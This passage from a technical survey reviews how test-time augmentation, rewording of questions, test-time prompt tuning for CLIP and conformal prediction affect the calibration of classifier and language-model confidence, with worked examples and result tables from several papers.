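$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[f(T_i(x)) = A\bigr]$$

A vote share is coarse, because $N$ votes allow only $N+1$ values. It is also noisy, because the share from $N$ random views has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/N}$, where $q$ is the share that unlimited views would give.

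| Views | Possible shares | Standard deviation if $q = 0.8$ | Chance of a unanimous vote for $A$ if $q = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.28 | 81% |
| 10 | 11 | 0.13 | 35% |
| 50 | 51 | 0.06 | 0.5% |

If one in ten alterations would change a model's answer, the model will usually give the same answer for two altered inputs, making that answer look certain. Testing fifty will almost always produce at least one different answer, but will cost fifty times as much as a single request if the service charges per request.

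The share measures how stable an answer is, not how likely it is to be right. Using it as a probability assumes that answers with a share of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, which counting does not guarantee.

### Rotated photographs

Pitas and Arbel (2024), in *Just rotate it!*, derived a rule for converting the share into a probability. For two classes, let $m$ be the log odds that the classifier privately assigns to its answer on the clean image, so that its hidden probability is $1/(1+e^{-m})$. Suppose that each alteration adds random noise to $m$, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The answer survives when $m$ plus the noise is still positive, which happens with probability

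$$q = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Solving for $m$ gives $m = s\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$, and the hidden probability follows:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a\,\Phi^{-1}(q)}}, \qquad a = s.$$

The true $s$ varies by image, and nobody outside the service can measure it. Pitas and Arbel therefore use one value of $a$ for all images and fit it on labelled examples. With $a = 1$, a vote share of 0.8 becomes a probability of 0.70, and a share of 0.9 becomes 0.78. A unanimous vote becomes 100% for any $a$, since $\Phi^{-1}(1)$ is infinite. With more than two classes, the rule divides the remaining probability equally among the other classes.

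The derivation recovers the classifier's own probability, which may be overconfident. Fitting $a$ to labels can correct some of that overconfidence, much as a temperature does. However, the search tried only nine values of $a$, with none between 1 and 10. A share of 0.8 becomes 0.70 when $a = 1$ and more than 0.999 when $a = 10$, so the search skipped many reasonable settings.

Pitas and Arbel tested ten pairs of network and dataset, drawn from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with four kinds of alteration: random noise on every pixel, rotations, elastic warping, and affine changes, which combine rotation, shifting and scaling. They chose $a$ and the strength of each alteration using 1,000 labelled images for each CIFAR dataset and 5,000 for ImageNet. The table shows one network per dataset. The last row is not from their paper and is explained below.

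| Source of the confidence | CIFAR-10, ResNet50, 50 views: ECE | Brier | CIFAR-100, MobileNet, 10 views: ECE | Brier | ImageNet, ViT-B/16, 2 views: ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 0.063 | 0.126 | 0.241 | 0.482 | 0.147 | 0.295 |
| Pixel noise | 0.046 | 0.120 | 0.165 | 0.450 | 0.143 | 0.291 |
| Affine | 0.056 | 0.137 | 0.075 | 0.459 | 0.135 | 0.325 |
| Elastic | 0.044 | 0.137 | 0.050 | 0.494 | 0.137 | 0.292 |
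| Rotation | 0.028 | 0.117 | 0.047 | 0.427 | 0.128 | 0.290 |
| Always the clean accuracy | about 0 | 0.122 | about 0 | 0.423 | about 0 | 0.272 |

The ECE fell in all 40 combinations of network and alteration, and rotations usually gave the best Brier score. Another advantage of rotation is that a user can produce it by turning the phone before taking the picture.

Pitas and Arbel attribute the weakness of pixel noise to a mismatch with their formula's assumptions. With pixel noise, the noise in $m$ differed more between images than with natural alterations, so equal shares could correspond to different probabilities. The noise in $m$ was also skewed, while the formula assumes a normal distribution. Over all datasets, their measures of these two mismatches correlated with ECE at 0.42 and 0.46, but within CIFAR-10 both correlations were negative.

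### A baseline of 100%

The baseline in the first row is easy to beat on ECE, because a user who trusts every answer completely has an ECE equal to the error rate, and almost any spread of votes lowers it. Even so, the Brier score was worse than the baseline's in 12 of the 40 combinations, mostly with affine and elastic changes.

A user with labelled images to fit $a$ could use them for something simpler, namely to measure the service's accuracy $a_0$ and report that number as the confidence in every answer. If the rest of the probability is divided equally among the other $K-1$ classes, the expected Brier score is

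$$1 - a_0^2 - \frac{(1-a_0)^2}{K-1}.$$

The last row of the table shows this forecast, which takes one query per image. On all three CIFAR-100 networks and all four ImageNet networks, it had a lower Brier score than every alteration tested. On CIFAR-10, the best alteration had a lower score than the forecast, by 0.001 to 0.005.

The votes carried information that the constant lacks. With rotations, the AUROC for MobileNet on CIFAR-100 was 0.81, which here means that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 81% of the time. The loss came from a drop in accuracy from 75.9% to 73.1%, evidently because the final class came from the votes on rotated images. By the formula above, that drop worsens the Brier score by 0.042, while the information in the votes improved it by 0.038. Keeping the answer to the clean photograph and using the votes only for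 the confidence, as V-ATTA does with probabilities, would probably have kept most of the benefit.

In a second experiment, Pitas and Arbel replaced the normal curve with a noise distribution measured on CIFAR-10 and applied it to CIFAR-100. For MobileNet with pixel noise, the ECE fell from 0.165 to 0.010, but the AUROC also fell, from 0.706 to 0.538, and the Brier score was 0.421. The constant forecast has nearly the same scores, so the low ECE reflects confidence that hardly varied between images.

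Going from 10 views to 50 improved the Brier score consistently across datasets, networks and alterations. Pitas and Arbel plot only the Brier score for this comparison, so the effect on ECE is unknown. If the vote share were used as the probability, the randomness of the votes would add $q(1-q)/N$ to the squared error. At $q = 0.8$ that is 0.08 for two views, 0.016 for ten and 0.003 for fifty, which leaves little to gain beyond fifty. The ImageNet tests used at most two views. Pitas and Arbel count four possible confidences with two views (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), although two plain votes allow only three shares. Either count leaves little room for calibration.

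### Reworded questions

Rewording a question is the text counterpart of rotating a photograph. In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) asked three small language models multiple-choice questions, each in ten different wordings, and recorded the most frequent answer and its share of the ten votes. Each model reworded the questions itself, without seeing the answer options. The four rewording styles ranged from swapping in synonyms to adding detail.

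Their theory resembles the one for images but assumes that the noise follows a logistic distribution, which has a convenient consequence. If its scale is $s$, the probability that $m$ plus the noise stays positive is

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/s}}.$$

When $s = 1$, the vote share equals the model's hidden probability exactly. A larger $s$ softens that probability, as a temperature of $s$ would. The value of $s$ won't necessarily give good calibration, so the strength of the rewording matters.

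Rewording cut the ECE substantially compared with assigning 100% confidence to a single answer. For Mistral 7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, expanding the question lowered the ECE from 0.258 to 0.133. Accuracy also fell, from 74.2% to 60.2%, and the Brier score barely changed, from 0.517 to 0.509. Yang, Chen and Pitas also compared the shares with the models' internal probabilities, which an outside user could not see. The best rewording had the lower ECE in eight of nine comparisons, but the internal probabilities had the better Brier score in seven.

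Yang, Chen and Pitas found that accuracy dropped slightly as they added rewordings and that the Brier score was best at about five. They suspect that some rewordings completely destroyed the meaning of the question. One of their examples suggests how a rewording can lower accuracy. The original question asks what part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the right option is saliva in the mouth. The expanded version asks which organ begins the process "through enzyme secretion", which points towards two wrong options that mention enzymes, in the stomach and in the small intestine.

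### Varied wording or simply more answers

An image classifier normally returns the same label each time it receives the same photograph, so its votes differ only when the photograph is altered. A language model usually samples its words at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Ten answers to one wording therefore also yield a vote share, and a fair test of rewording has to check whether it gives better probability estimates than that vote share.

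Yang, Chen and Pitas ran this comparison. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, ECE and Brier score on ARC-Challenge. The rewording column uses whichever of the four styles had the best Brier score.

| Model | One answer, 100% confidence | Repeated answers, one wording | Repeated answers, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.742 / 0.258 / 0.517 | 0.746 / 0.272 / 0.511 | 0.640 / 0.106 / 0.485 |
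| Llama 2 7B | 0.483 / 0.517 / 1.034 | 0.436 / 0.201 / 0.761 | 0.322 / 0.144 / 0.828 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.508 / 0.492 / 0.983 | 0.462 / 0.125 / 0.679 | 0.398 / 0.068 / 0.725 |

Across this and two other question sets, the best style of rewording gave a lower ECE than repeated sampling in all nine comparisons. The Brier score improved in only three, because the models got more questions wrong. Llama 2 7B's score of 0.828 is worse than the 0.75 it would get by assigning 25% to each of four options. Using each model's measured accuracy as its confidence on every question would have given Brier scores of about 0.43, 0.68 and 0.66 for the three models, better than any in the table. That method requires labelled questions, which vote shares do not.

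Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, reported more success with rewording. They tested five models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, and scored the original answer by its similarity to the answers given under other wordings, with less weight on wordings far from the original. The ECE was on average about half that of competing methods, and the gains levelled off near five rewordings. In their example, GPT-3 was asked whether Jay-Z will reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar, and it wrongly answered no with a probability of 92%. Repeating the same question would mostly have produced the same wrong answer. Four rewordings produced two yes answers and two no answers, which gave a confidence of 0.50.

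Gao and colleagues also tuned the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its words, so these results do not isolate the effect of wording. Raising the temperature improved calibration too, and their best configurations usually combined both changes.

### Equal numbers of answers

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied the number of wordings of each question while keeping the total number of answers fixed at six or twelve. The answers came either all from one wording or from several, such as "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?"

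The answers were free text, so Cox and colleagues measured disagreement instead of counting identical votes. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and added up the variances of those numbers over all the answers. This total splits into two parts:

$$U_{\text{total}} = U_{\text{within}} + U_{\text{between}}$$

$U_{\text{within}}$ is the average spread of the answers to one wording, and $U_{\text{between}}$ is the spread of the average answers to different wordings.

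They call their results calibration, but they measure AUROC, which is how often a wrong answer comes with more disagreement than a right one. AUROC would not change if every uncertainty were doubled. The table gives it in percent for 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions (NQ). Llama 2 chat is Llama 2 base after further training on human ratings to act as a chatbot.

| Answers | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | GPT-3.5, NQ | Llama 2 chat, TriviaQA | Llama 2 chat, NQ | Llama 2 base, TriviaQA | Llama 2 base, NQ |
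|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 from one wording | 79.0 | 66.8 | – | – | – | – |
| 1 from each of 6 wordings | 84.9 | 69.6 | – | – | – | – |
| 12 from one wording | 83.5 | 69.2 | 79.2 | 68.1 | 87.5 | 77.8 |
| 2 from each of 6 wordings | 86.4 | 72.0 | 83.6 | 73.1 | 88.1 | 77.9 |

For GPT-3.5, sampling one answer to each of six wordings ranked right answers above wrong ones at least as well as sampling twelve answers to one wording, so rewording the question helps in a way that drawing more samples does not. The gain depends on the model. Llama 2 chat improved by four to five points and Llama 2 base by less than one.

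Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to chat training, which they think makes a model more sensitive to phrasing. They calculate that if wording had no effect, $U_{\text{between}}$ would make up about 17% of the total when a model gives six answers to each of two wordings. On TriviaQA it made up 38% for the chat model and 34% for the base model. The base model's answers depended on wording almost as much as the chat model's, yet rewording hardly helped it, so sensitivity to wording can be only part of the explanation.

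They also report that paraphrasing did not reduce accuracy, unlike in the multiple-choice experiments. However, their baseline was already a randomly chosen paraphrase, so the comparison would have missed any accuracy lost by changing the original wording. The models in all these comparisons are also far weaker than current ones, and when a model answers nearly every such question correctly, there are few errors for rewording to detect.

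### Instructions to a robot

Rewording can also improve confidence estimates that a model does provide. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied models that take a camera image and a written instruction and output motor commands for a robot arm. The models choose each command from a list of discrete steps, and their confidence is the average probability of the chosen steps. Zollo and Zemel compared this confidence, measured before the first movement, with whether the robot completed the task.

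For each instruction, GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 rewordings, such as "Lift the black bowl" for "Pick up the black bowl". The robot acted on the original instruction, but the average confidence over the 20 rewordings replaced the original confidence. Each set of tasks had 500 simulated trials. The Brier scores are the single-event version, and the last column gives the score from always forecasting the success rate.

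| Model and tasks | Success rate | ECE, original | ECE, 20 rewordings | Brier, original | Brier, 20 rewordings | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.150 | 0.145 | 0.142 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 75.8% | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.207 | 0.197 | 0.183 |
| NORA, Spatial | 89.4% | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
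| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 86.0% | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.120 |

Rewording lowered OpenVLA's ECE by 24% to 40%, and the result held when Zollo and Zemel generated the rewordings with two other prompts. More rewordings generally helped, up to 20, the most they tried. The ECE of the other three models hardly changed. One of them, UniVLA, succeeded in 97.2% of its trials, so most of its ECE of 0.162 must come from underconfidence, as with the bone X-rays.

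Zollo and Zemel average the confidences from the different wordings, and each confidence belongs to the action that its own wording produced. Disagreement between wordings therefore cannot lower the average, which can differ from the original confidence only if unfamiliar wording raises or lowers the model's confidence. Rewording often changed OpenVLA's first movement, though only slightly. All six motion settings matched those for the original instruction in only 10% to 43% of cases. In effect the average measures how familiar the task is to the model, and it beat the constant forecast only on the Object tasks.

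### Questions about pictures

*Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tests the same idea on a much larger scale. It compares its own method with seven existing ones, including prompt ensembles, using five models that answer questions about images. The test set has about 30,500 questions, including some on medical scans and financial charts. The table gives averages over the five models, in percent.

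| Method | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model gives to "my answer is true" | 38.0 | 39.8 | 55.7 |
| Asking the model to assess its answer | 27.5 | 29.8 | 65.6 |
| Prompt ensemble | 18.5 | 26.1 | 60.0 |
| Trained probes, range over five methods | 7.1–15.3 | 18.4–27.2 | 63.1–78.6 |

The prompt ensemble had the best ECE and Brier score of the three prompt-based methods, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than asking the model directly did. Its AUROC was 43.4 on InternVL3.5, one of the five models, so wrong answers there tended to get higher confidence than right ones.

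The probes are small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal state whether its answer is right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained them on 20,000 labelled questions. A user of a closed service cannot build one, so for that user the prompt ensemble should be compared with the other two prompt-based methods.

### Mistakes that survive every wording

Voting cannot detect an error that the model repeats on every version of the input. If a model has learned the wrong date for a battle, it will probably give that date however the question is worded, and the vote share will be 1. The conversion formula for images also turns a unanimous vote into 100%, whatever the fitted scale. Suppose a model gives the same answer to every rewording of each of 70 questions, and 10 of those answers are wrong. Its confidence on the 70 questions is 1 and its accuracy is 0.86, and adding more rewordings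 does not change either number.

Such errors are common. On Natural Questions, the best result for GPT-3.5 was an AUROC of 72, so in more than a quarter of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer came with more disagreement. Fitting histogram binning to the vote shares on labelled examples makes the probabilities right on average, but it cannot separate the ten wrong unanimous answers from the sixty right ones. Labels are also needed when rewording is used to build sets of answers meant to contain the right one, as in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026).

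### Asking the model how sure it is

A user can also ask a chatbot to state its confidence, which takes one extra request instead of ten, but the number depends on how the user asks. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 language models. They measured robustness as one minus the average standard deviation of the confidence across rewordings. When they reworded the instruction to answer, stated confidence scored 0.986, meaning it typically varied by about 1.4 percentage points. When they reworded the request for the confidence, the score fell to 0.913, a variation of nearly nine points.

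A steady confidence score is not always a good one, since a score that never changes is perfectly steady. Xia and colleagues checked whether confidence changed when the meaning of the answer changed, and stated confidence hardly did. On PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects, its robustness was 0.98 but its ECE was 0.61. They left out vote shares because their own measures already compare several answers to one question.

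*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a prompt's tone can raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to the model's internal probabilities. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet in two ways how confident they were on 100 questions, and the two sets of confidence values had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. Even with a high correlation, one wording could produce higher confidence throughout, which would change calibration.

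Averaging stated confidence over several wordings would smooth out these variations but, as with the small medical images, would not remove an error that all the wordings share. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy on average, and all five models remained overconfident when the request was phrased differently.

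## Tuning a vision-language model on its augmented views

Combining predictions by vote shares, averages or learned weights leaves the model unchanged. Test-time adaptation changes part of the model, or of its input, to suit the data the model is about to classify. Some adaptation methods do this using the same kinds of views as test-time augmentation. Averaging views tends to lower confidence, while the usual adaptation raises it, so the two affect calibration differently.

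### A classifier that matches images to names

Most of this work uses CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match images with text. One network turns the image into a vector $v$, and another turns a phrase for each class $k$, such as "a photo of a wolf", into a vector $t_k$. The logit of a class is 100 times the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which measures how closely their directions agree. A softmax over the logits gives the class probabilities. The user can add a class by writing its name, without any labelled images, so this is called zero-shot classification.

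The factor of 100 makes confidence very sensitive to the text vectors. Similarities of 0.27 and 0.25 become logits of 27 and 25, which give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Increasing the gap between the similarities from 0.02 to 0.03 raises the confidence to 0.95.

The phrase before the class name, called the prompt, therefore affects both the answer and its confidence. Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, adjusted it separately for every test image:

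1. Make 63 randomly cropped views of the image and add the clean input, for 64 in total.
2. Classify all 64 with the standard prompt and keep the 10% whose probabilities have the lowest entropy, which are the most confident ones.
3. Average the class probabilities of the views kept.
4. Change the four vectors that represent the words "a photo of a" by one small step that lowers the entropy of this average.
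5. Classify the clean input with the new prompt, then restore the old prompt for the next image.

Tuning the model on its augmented views raised average accuracy from 57.2% to 60.8% on four collections of unusual ImageNet photographs and drawings. The method needs no labels, but it takes 64 runs of the image network and a gradient computation, which uses extra memory.

### Why a sharper average raises confidence

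Step 4 is entropy minimisation. It changes the prompt to reduce

$$H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_{k} \bar{p}_k \ln \bar{p}_k,$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average over the views kept. The true class does not appear in this formula, and the entropy is lowest when one class, right or wrong, has all the probability.

Suppose three views of an animal give "wolf" probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, with the remaining probability on "dog". The average for "wolf" is 0.60, with an entropy of 0.67. The tuning minimizes this entropy, so it favors a new prompt that raises the average to 0.75 and lowers the entropy to 0.56. If 60 of 100 such animals are wolves, test-time augmentation without tuning gives a perfectly calibrated 0.60. The tuned model is still right 60 times, but its confidence is 0.75.

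The gradient shows that this is no accident of the example. Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, derived it for any number of classes. With two classes, it pushes the log odds of view $j$ in proportion to

$$p_j(1-p_j)\,\ln\frac{\bar{p}}{1-\bar{p}},$$

where $p_j$ is the view's probability for the first class and $\bar{p}$ is the average. The logarithm is positive whenever the average favours that class, even by a small margin, so the push always favours the current leader. (All views share one prompt, so their probabilities may not move exactly as the gradient directs.) The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is nearly zero for a very confident view. The selection in step 2 therefore keeps the views that influence the prompt least.

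Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, measured the effect of prompt tuning on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older network misclassified. Tuning left the predicted class unchanged for 83% of the images. Accuracy on these images therefore stayed the same, but mean confidence rose by 12.9 percentage points and the ECE by 10.5.

### Remedies that keep the entropy loss

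Several earlier remedies add a penalty to the entropy or choose a better starting prompt:

- *C-TPT* (2024) pushes the text vectors of the classes away from their common centre, because prompts with widely spread vectors had been better calibrated.
- O-TPT pushes the text vectors towards right angles with each other, and *A-TPT* (2025) increases the variety of angles between them.
- *D-TPT* (2025) acts on how values are distributed within each text vector.
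- *Prompting without Panic* (2025) combines a penalty with a starting prompt based on class attributes, which a language model supplies. It reports an average ECE of 4.1%, against 11.7% for plain prompt tuning.
- *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) starts from a prompt around which the loss changes little, which adds no computation at test time.

A penalty can improve calibration by undoing the tuning. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared several penalties on eleven datasets. One of them, SoC, averaged 63.95% accuracy and 4.31% ECE, almost the same as untuned CLIP with its standard prompt (63.95% and 4.33%).

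### Tuning on the views, predicting on the clean input

Choi, Jang and colleagues argued in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (August 2026) that these remedies do not fix the main fault. The entropy loss applies to the average over altered views, but the final confidence comes from the clean input, whose prediction changes only as a side effect of the new prompt. After ordinary tuning, the class favoured by the views differed from the class predicted on the clean input for 20.9% of the images.

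Choi and colleagues replace the entropy with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another:

$$D(\bar{p}\,\|\,p) = \sum_k \bar{p}_k \ln \frac{\bar{p}_k}{p_k}$$

Here $p$ is the prediction on the clean input and $\bar{p}$ is the average over the views. The divergence is zero when the two agree, so tuning can lower confidence as well as raise it. If "wolf" has probability 0.90 on the clean input and 0.60 on average over the views, the divergence is 0.31. Lowering the clean prediction to 0.70 reduces the divergence to 0.02. Tuning can also change the average, because $p$ and $\bar{p}$ both depend on the prompt.

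Before averaging, the method rescales each view with its own temperature, $T_i = 10 - 9.9\,\alpha_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is the view's confidence. A view with confidence 0.95 gets a temperature of about 0.6, which sharpens its prediction, and one with confidence 0.50 gets about 5, which softens it strongly. The temperature is 1 at a confidence of about 0.91. Views below that confidence move towards an even split between the classes, so they have little effect on which class leads.

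The table gives average accuracy and ECE, in percent, for ten datasets of specialised images, such as flowers, aircraft and satellite photographs, and for the four unusual ImageNet collections.

| Method | Specialised, accuracy | Specialised, ECE | ImageNet collections, accuracy | ImageNet collections, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, standard prompt | 63.41 | 4.67 | 57.18 | 5.04 |
| Prompt tuning | 64.62 | 11.67 | 59.95 | 11.99 |
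| C-TPT | 64.48 | 5.32 | 59.55 | 5.82 |
| O-TPT | 64.12 | 4.46 | 57.82 | 4.88 |
| Kullback-Leibler objective | 65.71 | 3.65 | 59.64 | 3.55 |

The new objective cut the ECE of prompt tuning by about two thirds, but most of this cut only reversed the increase that tuning had caused. Compared with CLIP's standard prompt, the ECE fell by 1.0 and 1.5 points, and accuracy rose by 2.3 and 2.5 points. On the satellite photographs, the ECE was 9.56%, higher than the standard prompt's 7.40%.

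Both parts of the method contributed on the specialised datasets. The view temperatures alone lowered the ECE from 11.67% to 8.70%, the divergence alone to 6.18%, and the two together to 3.65%. Choi and colleagues also found that ordinary tuning lowered entropy by 0.50 on correct predictions and by 0.44 on wrong ones, so it sharpened both almost equally. The new objective lowered entropy by 0.25 on correct predictions and raised it by 0.14 on wrong ones.

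That pattern suggests better refinement as well as better calibration. But Choi and colleagues leave measures such as the Brier score and log-likelihood to future work, so their results do not show how much the probabilities improved overall. They also did not test how sensitive the method is to its two temperature limits, 0.1 and 10.

### Restoring the original confidence

A temperature can also correct the confidence after ordinary tuning. This setting has no labelled validation images, so two groups used CLIP's original predictions as the reference. Liang and colleagues fit one temperature per test image, so that the tuned model's confidence on its most confident altered views matches CLIP's original confidence on the same views. This cut the average ECE on their eleven datasets from 11.30% to 4.28% and left accuracy at 65.19%. In *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*,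 Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) had earlier rescaled the logits to their range before tuning, which lowered the ECE only to 9.94% in the same comparison.

Jiang and colleagues soften a prediction only if tuning has lowered its entropy, and only until the entropy is back at its original level. On ImageNet and the four unusual collections, this lowered the average ECE of prompt tuning from 11.60% to 5.16%. The negative log-likelihood, a proper score, also improved, but proportionally much less, from 1.67 to 1.60.

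Both corrections depend on CLIP being well calibrated before adaptation. On Caltech101, a set of photographs of everyday objects, CLIP was underconfident. Another adaptation method raised its confidence and cut the ECE from 5.07% to 1.69%, but restoring the original entropy raised the ECE to 5.38%.

### How much the tuning adds

Most of the benefit may come from the views rather than the tuning. Sukumar and Thayasiyam varied one stage at a time on ImageNet-A and averaged the predictions from the selected views to get the final answer. Selecting the confident views accounted for 18.94 percentage points of accuracy, and the averaging method for 2.13. The gradient step changed accuracy by −0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Shu and colleagues' version answers from the clean input, so the views can influence its answer only through the gradient step. But a user who has already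 computed predictions for 64 views can skip the tuning and average the selected predictions, which is a form of test-time augmentation.

Other comparisons also found little benefit from more elaborate tuning. In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 adaptation methods under the same conditions and found limited gains over the original prompt tuning, often with worse calibration or robustness. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) found that increasing the size or number of gradient steps brought diminishing returns, and that the quantity and quality of the views mattered more.

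An average over selected views may still be overconfident because, although averaging lowers confidence relative to the views averaged, these are the most confident six or so of 64. Liang and colleagues combined the clean prediction with the selected views and raised accuracy on the four ImageNet collections from 60.74% to 62.95%, but found that averaging alone could harm calibration. With their temperature, the ECE was 5.38%, compared with 11.90% for prompt tuning.

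When the average is wrong but at least one view is correct, confidence is also a poor guide to which views are correct. Sukumar and Thayasiyam found that such cases made up 49% to 73% of all errors, and that in these cases a correct view had lower entropy than a wrong one only 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. Ranking views partly by how much of the photograph each crop contains raised average accuracy over 15 datasets from 63.2% to 64.2%.

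### Style changes as a test of the answer

Entropy minimisation causes the same problem when a model adapts continuously to a stream of images. When Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) used it to adapt a network to noisy CIFAR-10 photographs in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, the calibration error tripled. Their remedy uses altered copies of an image only to check the network's answer. The check requires no gradients, though another method may still adapt the network.

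The alterations take place inside the network. Its first layer produces a set of channels, and the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel mostly reflect style, such as lighting or contrast. The method adds random noise to both and rebuilds the channel values $f$ with the new mean $\mu'$ and standard deviation $\sigma'$:

$$f' = \sigma'\,\frac{f-\mu}{\sigma} + \mu'$$

The rest of the network classifies 20 such copies. The fraction that receive the original answer, $\gamma_{\text{style}}$, is a first estimate of the probability that this answer is correct.

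A network that has stopped paying attention to the image would also pass this test. The method therefore makes further copies in which noise damages the content, and measures the share $\gamma_{\text{content}}$ that still gives the original answer. The final confidence is

$$\gamma_{\text{style}}\,(1-\gamma_{\text{content}}).$$

If 18 of 20 style copies and 2 of 20 damaged copies keep the answer, the confidence is $0.9 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.81$. If a network calls every input "cat", all copies keep the answer and the confidence is $1 \times (1 - 1) = 0$. But the rule also lowers the confidence of a correct answer that stays the same on damaged copies.

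Nam and colleagues tested the method on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet photographs, with five adaptation methods and three network architectures. It had the lowest ECE in 63 of 72 settings. On average, its ECE was 13.0 percentage points lower than that of four conventional calibration methods, with a gap of 10.4 points when the type of corruption stayed the same and 15.6 points when it changed during the test.

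That average includes some very weak competitors. One of them, which estimates a temperature for the new data from labelled training data, had an ECE of 44.8% on CIFAR-10 with a fixed type of corruption, against 7.7% for the style check. Against the best of the four competitors for each dataset and type of stream, the style check's advantage was between 2.5 and 8.3 points, with a mean of 5.7. The main comparison reports only ECE and accuracy, so it does not show whether the style check is also better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

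On the wolf and dog views from earlier, the three methods turn the same predictions into different confidences. Averaging gives "wolf" 0.60, and entropy minimisation raises that to 0.75 or more. Counting answers gives 0.67, because the model labels two of the three views "wolf". Averaging and counting lower the confidence when the views disagree, whereas entropy minimisation uses the views to push the model further towards the answer it already ranks highest.

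## Prediction sets built from augmented views

The methods so far attach a probability to one predicted class, whereas conformal prediction returns a set of classes, such as "wolf or dog", and guarantees that the set contains the true class at a rate the user chooses. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). The guarantee does not require calibrated probabilities, but a model that often gives the true class a low probability produces large, uninformative sets. Test-time augmentation can make these sets smaller.

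### From a threshold to a guarantee

The simplest version uses $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training the model:

1. Score each example by one minus the probability that the model gives to its true class.
2. Choose an error rate $\alpha$, such as 0.05 for a 95% guarantee, and sort the scores. The threshold $\hat{q}$ is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest.
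3. For a new input, score every class as if it were the true one, and return all classes with a score of at most $\hat{q}$.

If the new input comes from the same source as the labelled examples, the score of its true class is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ positions among all the scores. It falls in the first $k$ with probability $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$ for the $k$ in step 2. This argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the examples, including the new one, is equally likely.

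Suppose a user wants an 80% guarantee and has nine labelled photographs, whose true classes received probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40, 0.04 and 0.01. The threshold is the eighth smallest score, $1 - 0.04 = 0.96$, so each set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.04. A new photograph with "wolf" at 0.55, "dog" at 0.25, "fox" at 0.08, "coyote" at 0.06, "cat" at 0.04 and "bear" at 0.02 gets a set of five classes. If the eighth photograph's true class had received 0.15 instead of 0.04, the threshold would be 0.85 and the set would contain only "wolf" and "dog".

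The threshold depends on the labelled examples that the model handles badly. Raising the probability of one such example's true class from 0.04 to 0.15 does not correct the prediction, but it can shrink the prediction sets for all other inputs.

### Weights first, then the threshold

Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025) used this effect in *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*. Their scores build on the cumulative probability needed to reach a class:

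$$c(x,y) = \sum_{k:\,p_k > p_y} p_k + u\,p_y$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. In the example above, "cat" would score 0.94 plus up to 0.04. This score is called APS. Most of the experiments use RAPS, which adds a penalty to keep the sets small.

Even with RAPS, sets can be very large. An earlier draft of *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* reports that at a 99% guarantee, one ImageNet photograph in ten received a set of more than 100 classes. Of all the classes in the sets, 47% had a probability below 0.001, the chance of a random guess being right. The sets were also unstable, since flipping the photographs left to right changed the set size for 75% of them.

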